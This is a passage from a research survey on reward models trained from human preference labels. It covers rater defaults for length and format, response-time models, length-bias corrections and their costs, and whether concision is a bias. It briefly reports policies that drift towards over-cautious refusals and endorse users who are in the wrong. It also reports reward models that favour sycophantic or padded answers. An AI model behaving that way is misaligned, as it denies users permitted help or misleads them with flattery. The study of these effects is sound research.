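Swapping formats also leaves other defaults in place, such as a preference for familiar wording. It does not separate β from the gap in value either, since a content effect of 0.5 could come from a small difference in value that raters easily notice or a large one that is hard to see.

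### Giving raters more time or help

Another approach is to have some raters judge a pair quickly and others judge it with more time, better tools or more expertise. If the default is the same in both groups, subtracting one group's log odds from the other's removes it:

difference in log odds = (higher β − lower β) × ( R*(A) − R*(B) )

The sign then shows which answer is better, provided that the extra time or help really raises β.

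But the default may change too. In the earlier rational-inattention example, raters expected longer answers to be better. When the longer answer was in fact better, lowering κ from 2 to 1 reduced the share who chose it from 94% to 87%, because they relied less on that expectation. Subtracting the log odds would wrongly suggest that the shorter answer was better. Raising attention until raters can find the difference themselves is safer than inferring it from a small change in their votes.

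Experiments on time pressure also suggest that defaults matter more when people hurry. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, had 102 people choose between ways of dividing money with a stranger. They had to answer within two seconds in some rounds and wait ten seconds in others. Under time pressure, selfish people became more selfish and generous people became more generous. If hurrying only made people less consistent, their choices should have moved towards an even split between selfish and generous options.

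Chen and Krajbich explain this as a head start for the option that a person usually prefers. They assume that time pressure makes people settle for less evidence but does not change how quickly they gather it. There is also no correct way to share money, so the study shows how a default's influence can grow under time pressure but not whether it leads to mistakes.

More time doesn't guarantee more attention. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.

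Help from a language model can introduce the model's preferences into the labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two replies to a question about whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the user had seen, and the other added a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three raters who worked alone preferred the reply that mentioned the movie. All three raters with AI assistance chose the other reply.

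Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred the padded reply and praised its "thoughtful concluding paragraph", though the raters did not see the model's ranking. This pair was selected to illustrate how assistance can fail, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens. It does show that votes can change after assistance without moving towards deliberative value.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave raters different versions of an AI fact-checking assistant and asked them to judge whether sentences were true. It focused on sentences where the AI was less confident and, on its own, less accurate than people. The assistant's verdicts might therefore mislead raters, but its search results and quotations could still help them. An experiment that gave raters only this evidence would come closer to raising β without adding a new default.

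Extra information can also change what raters are judging. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) recruited 1,085 people to judge model answers and randomly varied whether they saw added context for the question. If the context reveals that the user is a child, raters might favour a simpler answer because the criterion has changed, even if they read both answers with the same care as before. To isolate the effect of attention, a study would need to give every group of raters the same description of the user and the task.

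None of these studies randomly varied how long people had to compare two model answers. Xing lists experiments on time, access to information and AI assistance as future work.

### Questions with known answers

If an analyst knows how much better one answer is, they can calculate β and the default from the raters' choices. Suppose A is known to be better by one unit, and raters choose it 79% of the time when it has the familiar format and 43% of the time when its rival does. As in the format experiment, quality contributes 0.5 to the log odds and format contributes 0.8. Because the quality gap is one unit, β must be 0.5.

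The tilted-bar task worked this way, so Xing could measure the sixfold range in participants' β. Tavares, Perona and Rangel ran the original experiment (*The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, 2017) and paid participants for correct choices.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply the idea to raters of model answers. They mix questions with known answers into the normal work, estimate each rater's commitment from the results, and pay a bonus to raters who pass a test. In one version of their model, commitment multiplies the score gap, as β does. They recommend questions that have highly certain answers and are formatted like the ordinary ones, so that raters do not recognise them. In experiments with online workers, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional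 attention checks did.

An estimate of β from known-answer questions applies to other questions only if raters examine both equally well. Pairs with highly certain answers are often easy to judge, so they can show whether a rater is trying, but not whether the rater would notice that a response leaves out a drug interaction. To test for that, someone has to plant hidden errors and have an expert confirm them.

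Layout also has to be balanced between correct and incorrect answers. If the correct answer is usually longer, a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues' multiplier doesn't account for a default separately, so it would treat that rater as committed.

### What response times add

The time a rater takes to choose may also help. Many psychologists describe quick choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence that moves a running total towards one option or the other. The person chooses when the total reaches a boundary at +a or −a, and a more cautious person has boundaries further apart. The drift is the average speed at which the total moves. The log odds of the choice are 2a × drift, so without the times the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

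Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple consequence of the model. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Then:

average choice / average time = drift / a

Suppose raters split 55 to 45 on two pairs, so the average choice is 0.1 for both. The log odds are 0.2, which makes a × drift equal to 0.1. If the first pair takes one unit of time on average, drift / a is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, so the drift is 0.1 and a is 1. If the second pair takes four units, drift / a is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, so the drift is 0.05 and a is 2. Raters were more cautious about the second pair (higher a) and had weaker evidence (lower drift), although the labels split the same way.

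Sawarni and colleagues treat the drift as the difference in reward and assume that all raters have the same reward function. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images, using response times along with choices gave better estimates than using choices alone.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, allow raters to have different preferences. Suppose the boundary a is 1 for everyone, 70% of raters prefer A with a drift of 1, and 30% prefer B with a drift of 3. About 62% of choices go to A, but the average drift is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which favours B. The raters who favour B take less than half as long on average, so response times show that their preference is stronger. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together determine the average drift, even if each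 rater makes only one anonymous choice. Their method requires all raters to have the same boundary, but the researchers don't need to know its value.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes that choices alone are not always enough to adapt a reward model to a new kind of rater. Choices and response times together are enough if the diffusion model is correct and its boundary is known.

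These methods assume that the running total starts midway between the boundaries, so they cannot represent a default in favour of one answer. If the total started closer to the default's boundary, people should choose the default faster as well as more often. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* found some evidence for this when people chose between items from categories they liked more or less. Blocks of choices with a stronger bias towards the default also tended to have a stronger bias in response times, with an average correlation of 0.24. Response times might therefore help to identify a default, but only if the model includes one.

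In Xing's analysis of the tilted bars, one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and by how much, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about the size of the difference alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Because each response time adds so little information, estimating a difference well would require many timed choices.

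Xing argues that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that raters haven't noticed. The tilted bars can't test this because both bars were fully visible. A rater who has never heard of the drug interaction gets no evidence from its omission and may take just as long as if the answers were equally good. The drift reflects the difference that raters perceive, which is closer to β × δ than to δ.

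Reading time is a further complication. Participants in the bar task took 1.85 seconds on average, while *HREF* (2024) reports about 180 seconds for a comparison of two model answers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. If they read every word, their speeds ranged from about 140 to more than 550 words a minute. The researchers checked the times of one annotator, a professional reader, for signs of rushing and found a steady pace.

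Such differences in reading speed could easily hide the effect of a strong preference. Longer answers also take longer to read, so a method that ignored reading time would underestimate the strength of preferences between long answers. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method to tolerate small errors in the estimated reading time, but the errors may be large for long texts. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets of preferences between model answers do not yet record response times.

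### Where raters look

In the tilted-bar task, people tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, but they may have looked at it longer because they already favoured it. Tavares and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 20 people. In each trial, the researchers picked one bar at random and left both on the screen until the person had looked at that bar for at least 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2. Choices shifted towards the randomly picked bar, so looking can influence a choice as well as reflect it. No participant reported noticing that their gaze affected how long the bars stayed on the screen.

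In Tavares and colleagues' fitted model, the bar a person isn't looking at gets only 36% of its usual weight. Looking longer therefore helps a good option more than a poor one, whereas Xing's default adds the same amount whatever the option's quality, so an additive default is at best an approximation to how gaze affects choice.

If gaze had a similar effect on people comparing text, raters could favor a long answer just because it takes longer to read. But raters also learn what an answer contains as they read, including its mistakes, so spending more time on it could make them like it less. An eye-tracking study of raters could separate these effects by randomly varying how long each answer stays on the screen without changing the text.

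## Which corrections work, and what does each assume?

Labels alone cannot show how much of a reward model's score comes from raters' default preferences for things like length and format, so anyone who corrects the score has to assume which part does. Engineers commonly assume that length adds nothing to an answer's value, which lets them measure how strongly scores correlate with length and subtract the effect.

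Suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.10 to an answer's score because raters favor length by default, and another 0.15 because longer answers usually have better content. An engineer who subtracts the full 0.25 per unit also removes the credit for content. If raters would value two answers equally on reflection, the corrected model scores the longer one 0.15 lower per extra unit, whereas the uncorrected model scored it 0.10 higher.

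### Balancing the data or splitting the score

To remove the advantage of length from the training data, Singhal, Xu and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. Lamparth and colleagues report in a survey of corrections that the correlation between length and score on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than chance. It fell by 8.1 points on Stack and 6.9 on RLCD. The policy trained on balanced data beat the ordinary one 57% of the time on Stack but 44% of the time on RLCD.

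In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN, a method that trains the reward model to give each answer two scores whose sum predicts the raters' choices. Extra terms in the loss push one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. Engineers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other. The remaining score's correlation with length was close to zero, and it lost little accuracy. Policies trained on it performed better than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

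A 2025 study by Bu and colleagues found that balancing and splitting each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Balancing also lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points. The policy trained with balancing wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model. It won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. ODIN's policy roughly tied with the ordinary one, winning 28% and losing 31%.

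Bu and colleagues then kept the length number but let its weight depend on the prompt. That policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens against its opponent's 261. GPT-4o judged a single training run, so the margin is uncertain, but the result fits earlier evidence that the value of extra length depends on the question.

### Adding pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by training them further on a dataset enlarged with new pairs of answers. They built these pairs from rewritten answers like those in their tests, and labelled the version with more of a feature, such as length or jargon, as worse.

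Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between models and people in how often they chose the version with more of the feature fell further, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The two measures can differ because a model may choose the jargon version as often as people do, but in different pairs. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady.

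The correction went too far for structure and sycophancy, apparently because the labels always mark the version with more of the feature as worse. People strongly preferred the structured versions, however, and were evenly divided over the sycophantic ones. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would disagree with people about most structured answers.

A milder correction would be to mark such pairs as ties, which would teach the reward model that a feature adds nothing, rather than that it is a fault. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model of preference training, ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features without harming what the model learns about quality. Someone still has to decide that the two versions are equally good.

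### Correcting the score without retraining

Engineers can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount per character. A more flexible method, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. This method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjusted the reward model's internal workings instead. They measured five features in 500 test examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They then identified the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, their method holds those neurons at their median values so that the features have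 less influence on the score.

In one example, a well-formatted answer claims that an "autumn hormone" turns leaves red. The reward model FsfairX scored it slightly above a plain, correct answer, at −3.03 against −3.05. With the neurons fixed, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.06 against −3.13.

On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style in hard comparisons and the plainer style in easy ones, FsfairX performed as follows:

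| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting a length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the curve turned a preference for rich style into a preference for plain style. Fixing neurons avoided this, mainly because it changed so little. It worked slightly better on GRM, a smaller reward model, raising its hard score from 45.7% to 47.6%.

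Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected scores to label training pairs for Llama 3 8B. With GRM, fixing neurons raised the trained policy's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The fixed penalty raised the adjusted rate to 44.5% but lowered the ordinary rate to 40.2%. Fixing neurons did not make the policy's answers shorter: they averaged 2,201 characters, compared with 2,193 without the correction.

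Fein and colleagues looked for a single direction in the reward model's internal state. They gave the model concise and verbose correct solutions to the same mathematics problems and recorded the list of numbers it computes just before the score. The average list for verbose solutions minus the average for concise ones, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. For a new answer with internal state h, they replaced h with:

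h − (p · h) p

If p were (1, 0), a state of (3, 4) would become (0, 4), and the score could no longer depend on the first number. The method assumes that the direction p carries little information about quality. It compares equally correct solutions, so it can still apply if longer answers are better in general. It can also correct a reward model that unfairly penalises length.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, another general test, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues concluded that performance had not meaningfully worsened, but their test for this allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The method failed to correct deference to users, because removing the direction for agreement could not reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without other losses, such as less support for their correct ones.

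Lamparth and colleagues compared the curve with the removed direction by having five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers. Across all prompts, the curve cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But this kind of selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Scores for different prompts have no common zero point, so a curve fitted to all of them probably reflects which prompts attract long answers as well as how length affects the score.

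Removing the direction cut the same-prompt correlation to 0.04. For four reward models, the answers the corrected model selected beat those the uncorrected model selected 51.5% to 54.4% of the time, but for the Allen Institute's model they won only 46.2% of the time. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because of the old DeBERTa model.

### Reweighting the training pairs

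Wang, Donoway and Murfet raised the hard score on RM-Bench by 14 points by reweighting the training pairs. They started from an ordinary trained reward model and made many slightly altered copies that still fitted the labels well. For each copy, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. If copies that fit a pair better also do better on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the hard score.

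They then calculated weights for 74,508 pairs, swapped the labels on the 5.3% with negative weights, and trained a new reward model. They aimed for a lower loss on hard comparisons and a higher loss on easy ones, so the 14-point fall in the easy score was partly intended.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, where accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. The method had treated these pairs as examples of length bias and given them an average weight of 0.27. In 27% of them the weight was negative, which reversed the label and trained the new model to prefer the refusal. Restoring all 2,112 pairs to normal weight removed about two-thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

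Setting separate targets for each kind of prompt nearly eliminated this problem. The hard score then rose by 10.2 points and the easy score fell by 5.6, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the simpler target.

Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the method was correcting for more than length. But it requires a lot of computation: calculating how each pair affects the benchmark took about 2,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips. SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026) needs no training and suppresses formatting features at scoring time. It raised another reward model's hard score by 10.3 points but lowered its easy score by 5.5.

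### Discounting labels that look biased

In the method of Horter and colleagues, the language model that looks for cognitive biases, or detector, reads the prompt and both answers and gives the chosen answer a bias score between 0 and 1. The label's weight, which multiplies the score gap in the loss, is:

weight = σ( steepness × ( threshold − bias score ) )

A high bias score brings the weight close to zero. The score depends on the answer chosen, so a rater who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps a high weight even though the question misleads most people.

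To test the method, the researchers took questions designed to trigger biases and simulated raters who gave three biased labels for each sound one. The biased answer scores higher if all labels have equal weight, but the sound answer scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6, if each biased label has a weight of 0.2 and the sound one has a weight of 0.8.

After training on these labels, a policy based on Mistral 7B answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, up from 42.4% before training. Policies trained with the same weight for every label answered about 1.7% correctly. With five biased labels for each sound one, the method still reached 53.5%.

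These results depend on a detector that recognises the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the detector identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time.

A detector that shares the raters' default would make the bias worse. If it gave three biased labels a weight of 0.8 each and the one sound label 0.2, the biased labels would outweigh the sound one by 2.4 to 0.2, or 12 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Horter and colleagues tested how random detector errors affect the weights, but a shared default would produce errors that all point the same way. They guarded against such errors by checking the detector on 20 examples of each bias with known answers and reversing its scores where it was consistently wrong. Anyone who used the method on ordinary comparisons would need a similar set of known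 answers.

The experiments covered biases in reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy, but not biases toward length or format, where the risk of a shared default may be greater. In the markdown test described earlier, four of the five model judges favoured formatted answers much more often than people did, so they might not flag a rater who did the same.

### When the bias moves to another feature

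Even a correction that removes the intended bias can push a policy towards a different one, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. The covariance condition for policy training explains how. If a correction subtracts k × length from the reward, the average of another feature, g, changes by about:

−k × Cov(g, length) / λ

Suppose the starting model's confident answers tend to be short, because hedging takes words. If the covariance between confidence and length is −0.3, with k = 0.5 and λ = 1, the correction raises average confidence by 0.15. The same rule applies to average quality, so quality falls if the starting model's longer answers are usually better.

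Benchmarks can miss this because they use a fixed set of answers, and features may be correlated differently in the answers that the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed benchmark can always tell a good correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark includes every answer's true quality. In their proof, a reward model adds up three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the benchmark. Four starting models differ only in how length is correlated with the other two features. With λ at 1, the correction has these effects:

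| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so their benchmark scores are identical. Substitution here means any change in another surface feature when quality does not improve, including a decrease, such as the fall in confidence in the third row. The proof also requires benchmark answers that differ from the starting model's own. If the benchmark used the starting model's answers and λ were known, an analyst could estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by e^(score/λ).

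The researchers looked for substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a strong Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
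| Factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer is stated more confidently than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the largest penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers and did as well as before on multiple-choice questions. But it got many more factual questions wrong when it had to supply the answer itself, and its stated confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems.

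Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence of harm. Confidence rose by only 4 points while factual accuracy fell by 15, and they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the rise. There was also little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens. The 8-point penalty left answers 22 tokens shorter than before training, so overcorrection could explain much of the damage. With the 4-point penalty, which kept length close to its starting value, the changes in accuracy and confidence could have been due to chance.

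A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. In the training experiment, however, the policy did not become clearly more likely to abandon an answer when the user objected. In a 2025 test by Miao and colleagues, policies trained with a length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals, though the researchers gave only examples as evidence.

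Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution, in which a bias moves from the corrected feature to another one. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers or train a policy, with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside an independent measure of quality. These tests could still miss a bias that moved to a feature nobody measured.

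| Method | Assumption | Measured gain | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing data by length (Singhal and colleagues; Bu and colleagues) | Length is worthless in itself | Policy beat the ordinary one 57% of the time on one dataset | Accuracy down 3 to 9 points; failures more than doubled where raters favoured the longer answer |
| Separate length score (ODIN) | Length is worthless in itself | Better answers at equal length | Same rise in failures; no advantage in a later test |
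| Added pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | More of the feature always makes an answer worse | Disagreement with people down from 39.4% to 32.5% | Overcorrected for structure and sycophancy |
| Fixing neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | Neurons that follow style say little about quality | Length-adjusted win rate up 4.4 points with GRM | Hard score down 0.8 points for FsfairX; answers no shorter |
| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | The direction for verbosity says little about quality | Same-prompt length correlation down from 0.10 to 0.04 | RewardBench 2 down 0.8 points; worse selections for one reward model in five |
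| Reweighting pairs (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) | The benchmark represents the bias correctly | Hard score up 14.2 points | Easy score down 14.0 points; about 2,000 processor-hours |
| Discounting suspect labels (Horter and colleagues) | The detector does not share the raters' default | 67.6% correct, against 1.7% with equal weights | Almost no gain where the detector missed the bias |
| Length penalty in training (Lamparth and colleagues) | Every extra token is equally unwelcome on every prompt | Answers down from 204 to 170 tokens | Factual accuracy down from 56% to 41% |

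## When is a preference for concise or familiar answers a bias at all?

Length and layout may matter to the people who use the answers, although several of the corrections above treat them as worthless in themselves. Someone who wants one fact gets it sooner from a short answer, and a cook can find the next step more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read and a 30-word answer takes about 8. A rater may prefer the short answer because it saves that time, in which case a correction that removes the preference would make the reward model worse.

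A reward model learns the same scores whether raters prefer concise answers by default or because they value concision after deliberation, so we cannot tell from the labels whether the preference is a bias.

### An ounce, a medicine and a leaking tap

Suppose a user asks how many grams there are in an ounce. One answer gives the figure, and the other adds three paragraphs on the history of the unit. A rater who prefers the first hasn't overlooked anything the user needed, and would probably still choose it after reading all of the second.

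In the earlier medicine example, the short answer leaves out a dangerous interaction. Most raters who chose it would presumably change their minds if they knew what was missing.

Another user asks how to fix a leaking tap. A long answer restates the question, gives the same instruction in three ways and ends with a summary, while a short answer gives the instruction once. A rater may choose the long answer because it looks careful, but would probably switch to the short one after noticing the repetition.

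The medicine example also shows that a sensible preference can cause a reversal. Suppose brevity is worth 0.4 units to the user, and leaving out the warning makes the answer 4 units worse. Raters can easily see which answer is shorter, so brevity adds its full 0.4 to the log odds of choosing the short answer. They rarely notice the missing warning, so the omission subtracts only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The log odds are therefore 0.2, and 55% of raters choose the short answer although it is worse by 3.6 units.

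Xing's equation has a single β for each pair. With β at 0.05, the quality difference contributes −0.18, and the remaining 0.38 can only count as a default. A large default in a fitted model therefore doesn't prove that raters like something worthless, because they may like something useful that is much easier to see than the answer's faults.

### The intended criterion and the undistorted choice

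Xing lets the people who commission the labels set the standard, and gives a preference for concise answers as an example of a default that a reward model can fit perfectly. This preference is a default only if the standard gives brevity no weight. If the instructions tell raters to prefer the shortest complete answer, raters who make the same choices are following the instructions.

A stated criterion makes it clear whether the raters' preference is a bias in the examples of the ounce, the medicine and the tap. But many developers ask only for "helpful" answers and don't say how much to value the user's time. The criterion may also serve the developer better than the user. A company that earns more when people spend longer on its site could define long answers as better and call its raters' preference for short ones a bias.

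Horter and colleagues look instead for the preference a person would express without the bias. This keeps the rater's own values as the standard, and it works well for the Linda problem, where probability theory shows which answer is wrong. It also works for the medicine example, because the distortion comes from ignorance and can be removed by telling the rater about the interaction.

It is much less clear which part of a preference for numbered lists should be removed. People find lists easy to read partly because they have read so many, but someone who had never seen one would not be a better judge of written recipes. Anyone who calls this preference a distortion is assuming that lists have no value of their own, which is the point in dispute.

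Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They answer that their method applies only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. No comparable body of experiments shows that choosing a bulleted answer is irrational.

They also argue that people use mental shortcuts to save time, and that language models don't need them because they lack the same limits. This is a good reason for a model not to copy human shortcuts when it works out an answer, but a weaker reason to ignore a preference for short answers, since the reader still has limited time.

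### Preferences that people form while answering

Xing and Horter and colleagues both assume that there is something definite for a rater to value. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. In one study, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss |
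|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

In one experiment, people chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, each of which gained 9 chips on average. They chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists repeated such experiments with larger stakes and other controls. They expected the effect to vanish, but it mostly persisted.

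Slovic argues that people sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on another because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. The share of these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. Slovic also warns against assuming that the choice shows the true preference and that only the price is biased.

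Judgements of model answers can also depend on how raters are asked. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to score answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately to choose between pairs of the same answers. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of comparisons. This figure includes cases where two answers tied on one measure but not the other, and people gave many answers the top score, so reversals were probably much less common. In the cases the researchers examined, people sometimes gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both.

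The form of the question also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices between answers, then used each to select the best of several answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the answers selected by the choice-trained model led the original language model's by 11.2 points, and those selected by the score-trained model led by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the leads were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained model.

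If raters form their preferences as they answer, they may have no earlier preference that length or layout could distort. This does not make every judgement arbitrary. Almost anyone who understands the question wants the right dose of a medicine, however the question is asked. Slovic also notes that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Bias is hardest to identify when two answers have different merits and the rater has never had to weigh those merits before.

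### What consistency checks find

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose testing whether raters have a preference before training on it. They would check whether a rater gives the same judgement on another day, when the wording or order changes, and on other items that involve the same value. They call a response a non-attitude if the person has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

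When raters have no real preference between two answers (a "non-attitude"), they can fall back on defaults. If a rater sees no difference in value between the answers but has to pick one, η alone determines the choice.

In the PRISM dataset, one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for an identical exchange with the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts do not show how common either is, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed and used their own judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. PRISM also showed up to four answers together at the start of a conversation, so the score for a reply to "Hello" could have depended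 on the other answers shown with it.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

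Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Inconsistency therefore did not act like random error, which would have left the two averages about equal.

But this analysis measures inconsistency by dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a topic, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for the same number of that rater's prompts picked at random. It does not compare repeated ratings. A rater who gave every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 would look perfectly consistent. A rater who gave a lower score to a self-harm question from someone trying to avoid the risks would look less consistent, although Ghafouri and colleagues count that distinction as correct in their own wording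 test.

The filter may therefore have removed some raters because they judged each request separately. This could also explain part of the 13-point gap, since a rater's scores will vary little if nearly all of them on a dangerous topic are close to 100.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority judgement changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, or how many judgements would change if the raters were split at random. It also doesn't show whether filtering raters improves a reward model.

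Even perfect consistency tests would miss the defaults that matter here. A rater who always prefers bullet points will still prefer them next week, on other topics, when the prompt is reworded, or when the answers swap places on the screen. A strong default makes a rater more consistent, so filtering for consistency would favour such raters. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly concede that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the tests while measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

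A further test could present the same content with and without bullet points and count any difference in scores as inconsistency. This would detect a formatting preference, but only because the test's designer had already decided that layout should not matter. Consistency tests can show that a rater has no settled preference, but not whether a settled preference is a good one.

### Features of the answer and circumstances of the choice

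Welfare economists have tried to respect people's choices without treating every circumstance that affects those choices as important. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call a circumstance an ancillary condition if it can change a choice but should not count in judging the options. Typical examples are the order of the options and the time of the decision. Roughly, they count x as better than y for a person if that person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

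One test for whether a condition is ancillary is to imagine handing the decision to someone else. A person who has to provide either a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which the recipient would choose, because the car's colour stays the same whoever decides. Colour is therefore not ancillary. Bullet points are not ancillary either, since they are still there when the user reads the answer. Screen order is ancillary, because the user never sees the rejected answer. On this view, engineers should correct for order but have no general justification for correcting for layout.

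Familiarity is more complicated because it depends on the reader as well as the text. Users benefit from answers they find easy to read, but when a rater finds an answer easy because they read chatbot answers all day, that ease doesn't show that users will benefit. Raters' preference for familiar wording is good evidence of value only if raters and users are familiar with the same things.

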